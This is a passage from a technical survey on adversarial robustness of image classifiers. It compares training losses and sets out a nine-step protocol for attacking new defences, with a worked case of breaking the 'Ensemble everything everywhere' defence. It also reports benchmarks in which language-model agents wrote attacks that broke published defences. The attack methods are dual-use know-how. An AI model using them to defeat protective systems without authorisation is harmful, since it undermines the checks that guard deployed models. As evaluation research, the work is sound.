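Most of the gain under AutoAttack remains without the module, so it must come from the weights learned with the new losses. Turning on the module adds 7.1 points under PGD, which uses cross-entropy, but only 0.7 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. The module therefore seems mainly to interfere with cross-entropy attacks, much as the MMC loss did on a larger scale.

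Gonçalves and colleagues ran standard checks for gradient masking. Accuracy fell with more attack steps and larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. The white-box attacks had access to the module's gradients, but the researchers report no attack designed for the module. One obvious attack would craft adversarial examples with the module off and test them with it on. The mask formula includes random noise, and if that noise stays on at prediction time, the attacker should average over it.

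### TRADES

Among the losses, TRADES has had the most lasting influence. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Let $p(x)$ be the network's list of class probabilities for image $x$. In its usual form, TRADES minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x')} .$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the prediction changes under attack, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With $\beta=6$, a common choice, the divergence adds 1.36 to the loss, so training mostly works to keep the prediction stable.

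Like TRADES, adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, but its attack maximises a different loss, so the penalty may be low only because the attack was not maximising it. The TRADES attack maximises the penalised divergence itself. It needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero.

The gain from TRADES over standard adversarial training depends on how the two are compared. RobustBench lists the original TRADES network at 53.08% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, at 44.04%. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained networks with both methods using the same settings, TRADES led by only 1.2 points on that architecture under AutoAttack (49.33% against 48.18%) and by 2.7 points on ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet, which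 has 200 classes, TRADES was slightly worse than standard adversarial training with both architectures. Most of the nine-point gap on the leaderboard therefore probably comes from other differences in training.

### Making the loss locally linear

Qin, Martens and colleagues took on gradient masking directly in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). If the loss is almost linear within the budget, its gradient at the clean image describes the whole region, and even a short attack finds a nearly worst perturbation. Writing $\ell(x)$ for the loss at image $x$, they measure the largest departure from linearity as

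$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\,\big| .$$

For any perturbation within the budget, it follows that

$$\ell(x+\delta)\le\ell(x)+|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x),$$

so the loss under attack stays small if all three terms on the right are small. Training minimises a weighted sum of them, with the middle term taken at the perturbation where the departure from linearity was largest.

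This penalty discourages the kind of masking seen in k-WTA networks. A staircase-shaped loss has zero gradient between jumps, so its whole rise counts as a departure from linearity. However, the guarantee depends on finding the largest departure, and the search uses gradient steps that could miss a narrow spike.

Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench lists 52.84% under AutoAttack, with 86.28% on clean images. Of the 49 networks that Croce and Hein tested, theirs was the only one whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was not lower than reported, so the original attack was about as strong as AutoAttack. The network roughly matches TRADES in robust accuracy and is 1.4 points more accurate on clean images, though the two use different architectures.

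### Hypersphere embedding

The group behind the MMC loss returned to feature geometry in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020). This time they kept the softmax and let the network learn the class directions. They scale the feature vector $g(x)$ and each class's weight vector $w_i$ to length 1, so a logit depends only on the angle between them:

$$z_i=s\,\frac{w_i^\top g(x)}{\|w_i\|\,\|g(x)\|}=s\cos\theta_i .$$

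During training, they also subtract a margin from the true class's cosine, so the feature has to lie clearly closer to its own class direction than to any other.

The network can no longer reduce its loss by making features or weights longer, as it could with the earlier losses, because length has no effect. The logits also stay between $-s$ and $s$, so with $s=15$ two logits can differ by at most 30. In MMC networks, gaps of more than 200 made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The inner attack can raise the loss only by turning the feature vector, which it must also do to change the label.

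The published results show no clear gain in robustness. RobustBench lists the hypersphere network at 53.74%. Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 53.42% on the same architecture, WideResNet-34-20, with standard adversarial training that they stopped before the network overfitted. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, a study of training settings, reached 54.39% with that architecture. The recipes differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the geometry, but they make a large effect unlikely.

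### Compared with more data and larger networks

The best network on RobustBench in April 2026 was the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on this leaderboard, none published after 2024, so the recent work on activations does not appear there. The 54.79% that Yu and colleagues reported in 2026 would rank about 61st, but it would be the best result for a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

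Some of the leading entries form pairs that differ mainly in one respect:

| Network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-28-10, revised TRADES-style loss | 20 million | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, revised architecture | 50 million | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 71.59% |
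| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

The revised loss, from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), and the revised architecture each added about 0.4 points. Going from the first WideResNet to the last, which was larger and used fifteen times as many synthetic images, added 6.4 points.

Dai and colleagues measured the effects of extra data and network size separately. With ReLU, adding six million synthetic images gained 9.1 points on ResNet-18 and 13.3 on WideResNet-28-10. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger network gained 5.6 points with those images but only 1.4 without them. PSSiLU's best gain, 4.5 points, is nearly as large as that 5.6-point gain, and it adds only two parameters, compared with about 25 million for the larger network.

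Longer training helps only if something prevents overfitting. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that doubling a ReLU network's training time raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. On CIFAR-10, two papers trained ResNet-18 baselines with ReLU. The baseline in the RCR-AF paper reached 49.82% after 400 epochs with weight averaging, while that of Gonçalves and colleagues reached 44.28% after 100 epochs. The training setups also differ in other ways, but the 5.5-point gap is larger than any gain from a new activation in either paper.

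A better activation may also matter less in a larger network. In the ImageNet experiments, SiLU's advantage over ReLU under PGD was 9.3 points on ResNet-50, but 4.9 points (51.2% versus 46.3%) on a much deeper and wider network with larger input images.

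## How to test a new activation or loss

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one method that works, while the designer of a defence has to argue that none does. No finite set of experiments can prove that every attack fails, but the nine steps below would catch the mistakes behind most of the broken defences described so far.

### 1. Write down the threat model and the decision rule

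The threat model specifies the perturbation norm and budget, and the attacker's goal and knowledge. The decision rule is the whole computation from image to label, including any preprocessing, voting or rejection. An MMC network, for example, returns the class with the nearest centre.

Testing a randomised defence also requires a rule for what counts as an error. Suppose a network labels an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs. If the attacker can submit the image 20 times and needs only one wrong label, the attack succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over 20 runs, it almost always labels the same image correctly.

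A defence's reported robust accuracy can be wrong if its code does something other than the stated rule. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found that the evaluation code for a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15% had not frozen the batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations using statistics of the images they receive, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 reduced robust accuracy to 1% or less. The evaluator should therefore take the decision rule from the code and freeze everything that only training should update.

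### 2. Train two baselines

Both baselines use the same architecture, data and training schedule as the new network, but with an ordinary activation and loss. One is trained normally and the other with adversarial training.

The undefended baseline is there to test the attack. Its accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should fall to about zero, and if it doesn't, the attack code is faulty. The adversarially trained baseline gives the robust accuracy that the new defence has to exceed. Taking that number from another paper is risky, since the two ResNet-18 baselines compared earlier differed by 5.5 points. If adding the new component to adversarial training lowers robust accuracy, the training attack is probably failing, and the designer should strengthen the attack or drop the component.

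### 3. Raise the budget until accuracy should be zero

The evaluator measures accuracy at budgets such as 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 out of 255, and increases the step size along with the budget. A budget of about half the colour range is enough to turn every image grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 should then be no better than chance (10%). With no limit on the budget, accuracy should be zero.

A curve that levels off above these values, or barely moves when the budget doubles, means the attack is failing. This happened with the undefended ballot classifiers of Mahmood, Verma and colleagues. The next two steps help to find the cause. A curve that reaches zero rules out only severe failures, because an attack can succeed at large budgets and still miss small perturbations.

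### 4. Inspect the logits, the gradients and the loss surface

Comparing the logits with those of the undefended baseline takes a minute and would have exposed the MMC network's gaps of about 200. The evaluator should also count the images whose gradient is exactly zero, and plot the loss on a two-dimensional slice,

$$L(x+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2),$$

where $d_1$ points towards a known adversarial example and $d_2$ is a random direction perpendicular to it. Large flat areas or dense spikes mean that plain PGD has little chance.

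Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the common failures into six measurements.

| What to measure | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss at the image | Zero, or an error | Repair the formula or use BPDA |
| Average relative change in the loss at 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 | 10% or more | Average over the randomness or over nearby images |
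| All points the attack visits | One fools the network, but the attack returns another that doesn't | Return the best point |
| Share of the attack's total progress made in its last ten steps | 1% or more | Take more or larger steps |
| Examples crafted on a substitute | They fool the substitute but not the defence | Use a closer substitute or a better loss |
| An attack with no budget | It fails | Change the loss |

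They take the first two measurements on a small sample before the attack, the next three after it, and the last one if the attack still fails. The third problem was widespread. The PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point it reached, even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

The radius in the second row, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is about 0.00002 per value, less than a thousandth of the usual budget. A loss whose jumps lie farther apart would pass, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement at larger radii.

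### 5. Attack the decision rule itself

The attack loss should measure how close the network is to a wrong decision. A good default is to run PGD with cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss, aiming at each wrong class in turn and starting from several random points. With 1,000 classes, the evaluator can limit the targets to the most probable wrong classes. The number of steps is high enough when doubling it no longer lowers accuracy.

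Running an attack with three losses, nine targets and five starts, at 200 steps per run, takes 27,000 gradient steps per image, so each attack should run only on the images that earlier ones failed to break. If changing the attack's loss lowers accuracy by many points, the evaluator should look for further losses. Cross-entropy is a poor choice as the only loss, since the search tool of Yao and colleagues selected it less often than the DLR and margin losses across 24 defences.

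Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences and sorted their attacks into six themes. Their general rule was to keep every attack as simple as possible. The last column lists which of these defences earlier sections cover.

| Theme | Defences, out of 13 | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, or a function close to it | 7 | k-WTA, error-correcting codes |
| Find the parts that matter and target those | 6 | Error-correcting codes, EMPIR |
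| Change the objective to make the attack simpler | 6 | MMC |
| Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack | 5 | None |
| Try different methods of optimising the loss | 5 | k-WTA, MMC, diverse ensemble, EMPIR |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 | k-WTA |

#### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can test the attack itself on a network that certainly has a weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues build one around each test image as follows:

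1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget around the image, and one point at a corner of the allowed region, where every value has changed by the full $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the feature vectors of all these points with the trained network.
3. Replace the final layer with a new linear one that has two classes. Train it to put the corner point in one class and the image and all the other points in the other.
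4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones.
5. Run the attack and check whether it finds a point in the corner point's class.

An adversarial example now exists for every image, so a good attack should succeed nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at a 95% success rate and also compare the attack with random guessing. If guessing does almost as well, the test was too easy.

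They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences that stronger attacks had broken. Eleven failed, including those of k-WTA, the MMC loss, the prototype loss and the error-correcting codes. EMPIR's evaluation passed although it was faulty. Its attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's existing mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the planted network classifies every starting image correctly.

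### 6. Compare with attacks that need no gradient

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. To check this, the evaluator runs a score-based attack such as Square Attack with at least 10,000 queries and a decision-based attack, and tries 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget on a few images. If any of these fools the model on images that survived the white-box attacks, the gradients are misleading. The evaluator can then estimate the gradients from differences in the loss, as in the attack on k-WTA.

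Score-based searches can work despite bad gradients because they keep a change only if it actually improves the loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how much this matters for attacks that can change a few pixels to any colour. On two networks trained to resist gradient attacks of this kind, the gradient attack failed on 75–84% of images, while a random search failed on 35–61%.

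The paper also works through a simplified case in which an attacker may change 20 of 1,024 pixels and needs ten of those to be among the 50 that help the attack. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. The calculation assumes that each helpful pixel visibly improves the loss. A defence that rounds its scores removes that signal, so this step should also include a decision-based attack.

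### 7. Transfer from a smoother copy

The best substitute is usually the defended network with the suspicious component removed or softened and the other weights unchanged. For k-WTA, this could be a copy with less sparse activations, and for a module such as MeanSparse, the same network with the module turned off. If examples crafted on the copy fool the defended network more often than direct attacks do, the component was masking gradients, and the evaluator should build the main attack on the copy.

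The attack must return its best attempt even when it fails on the copy. Pintor and colleagues warn that AutoAttack returns the starting image when it fails, so transferring its output makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### 8. Average over any randomness

For a defence that uses randomness, the evaluator averages the loss over many random draws at each attack step and doubles the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. If the randomness affects choices such as which unit wins, averaged gradients can miss part of the slope, so it is safer to estimate the slope from differences in the averaged loss. The evaluator can also fix the same random numbers for both the attack and the test. If accuracy then collapses, the defence depends on the attacker not knowing the draw.

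### 9. Run AutoAttack and combine all results

AutoAttack comes last because it is only a minimum and makes the result comparable with others. Let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if image $i$ survives attack $k$ and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\min_k a_{ik},$$

so an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. Two attacks that each leave 40% accuracy may together leave anything from 0% to 40%.

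### A worked example: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It needs no adversarial training and has three parts:

1. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and random changes in position, contrast and colour.
2. A separate linear classifier reads each of several layers, so the network produces several sets of logits.
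3. A rule called CrossMax combines them. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers. For each class, it returns the $k$-th highest result, with $k=3$ in the released code.

CrossMax can hide gradients. For example, suppose three layers give two classes the logits (5, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 3), and $k=2$. The first subtraction gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−2, 0), and the second changes nothing. CrossMax returns 0 for the first class and −2 for the second. The 0 stays constant under small changes, and the −2 comes from the second layer alone. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore learns nothing about the other two layers, whereas a plain average would depend on all three.

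The defence looked promising. Its developers had tested it with AutoAttack. They had also run an unlimited attack from a blank image towards a class such as "cat", and the result had cat-like features, as often happens with robust networks. This result also suggested that the attack could optimise the loss, at least for large changes, so step 3 would probably have given no warning.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each of the four PGD rows adds a change to the row before it.

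| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with an average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD, averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD, with more draws, other step settings and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of PGD and a similarly adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

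The first clear warning was that the loss slices from step 4 were full of large spikes, most of which vanished when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random numbers. The second was that the original attack found the planted example only 60% of the time. Even plain PGD then beat AutoAttack, probably because PGD's many steps made up for some of the randomness.

Replacing CrossMax, as in step 7, caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10, at 21 points. Averaging seems to add little in the table, but the next row also includes an increase in the number of draws, to as many as 100. In a separate test with APGD, using enough draws was crucial, though going beyond 100 gave no consistent gain.

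These figures come from 100 images, so an accuracy of 11% has a standard error of about three points. That error is far too small to affect the conclusion, but it means the last two rows are effectively equal.

The first version of this attack report was wrong because its code ran several attacks in a row and applied the limit to the change from the previous attack's output, not from the original image. The total change could therefore reach ten times the limit. Fort found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate script to evaluate them against the original defence and data. Every evaluation should do the same, and the second script should also check that the total change to each image is within the limit.

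### How far a machine can do this

Tramèr and colleagues claimed in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The table of attack themes partly supports this, since no theme applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences. But they also found that the necessary tools already existed, and Zhang and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, describe breaking a defence as mainly applying known techniques rigorously. If so, much of the work is a search that a computer could do.

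The simplest search builds a better fixed ensemble of attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, repeatedly add whichever attack and number of steps break the most additional images per step. They prove that this greedy rule reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and total steps on the network used to build the ensemble. They built two ensembles on adversarially trained networks and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The ensembles matched or beat existing ones on 44 of these defences and set a new lowest accuracy on 29. But most defences on that leaderboard use adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence about how well the ensembles would test a defence with an unfamiliar mechanism.

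Yao and colleagues' tool builds an attack for a particular defence. It first looks for layers to remove or replace on the backward pass. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. It lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points more than AutoAttack did on 10 of the 24 defences, but by less than 0.1 points more on five leading adversarially trained networks.

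AutoAttack left one defence that rejects suspicious images with 77.64% accuracy. The developers' own adaptive attack, combined with black-box attacks, left it with 31.6%, and Yao and colleagues' tool left it with 26.87%. A program therefore beat a hand-made adaptive attack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim from 2020. But people designed all of the tool's building blocks, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep designing new ones.

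Language-model agents can write attacks that are not on any list. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defences and counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value. The benchmark has two groups of defences, research code and versions that people had rewritten as exercises.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
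|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) shows where the agents failed. With the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. The agent never found the right fix for misleading gradients. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

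A designer testing a new defence already has working code, so the results on exercises may be the better guide to what an agent could do for them. But the exercises were simplified versions of known defences, and the models may have seen published attacks on those defences. All these agents also use models from mid-2025 or earlier. Later models are far better at long programming tasks, but there appear to be no newer results on image defences. For attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

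The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore too strong. When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can confirm the result by checking the images. But an agent's failure is not reliable evidence that the defence works, because the cause may be a library version. Running an agent before publication, alongside the nine steps, is worth the few dollars it costs.

### How certified bounds differ

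Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so a better attack can't overturn it unless the proof or the code contains a mistake.

One method computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take over the whole allowed region. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends of a unit's input range gives the output range. Under k-WTA, however, a unit's output also depends on the other units. When a unit may or may not win, its range has to include zero, and the bounds quickly become too loose to prove anything.

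Randomised smoothing works with any activation. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The evaluator has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 1,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about 0.62. The usual budget of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, so even this perfect result doesn't cover it. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

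### What passing proves and what to report

If a defence passes all nine steps, a competent attempt has failed to lower the upper bound on its robustness. How much confidence that justifies depends on the record of earlier defences, which is poor. Zhang and colleagues write that all empirical defences except those based on adversarial training have ended up broken. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. The default assumption is that the defence isn't robust, and a critic can refute the argument for robustness by finding a flaw in the evaluation, without breaking the network.

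Attacks by other people are stronger evidence. AutoAttack's result on the released network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, was less than two points below their own. A new defence can earn that kind of record only if others can attack it, so its authors should publish:

- the trained weights, the evaluation code and the attacked images, for the new network and both baselines
- the threat model and the decision rule, including what counts as an error if the network is random
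- accuracy under each attack and under all of them combined, with the number of images, steps, restarts, targets, random draws and queries
- the curve of accuracy against budget
- the attack's score on planted examples, next to the score of random guessing
- the adaptive attacks that failed, and why the authors expected them to work.

Researchers rarely list their failed attacks, but such lists save the next attacker from repeating the same attempts. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that weak adaptive evaluations persist partly because attack papers usually show only the final, successful attack.
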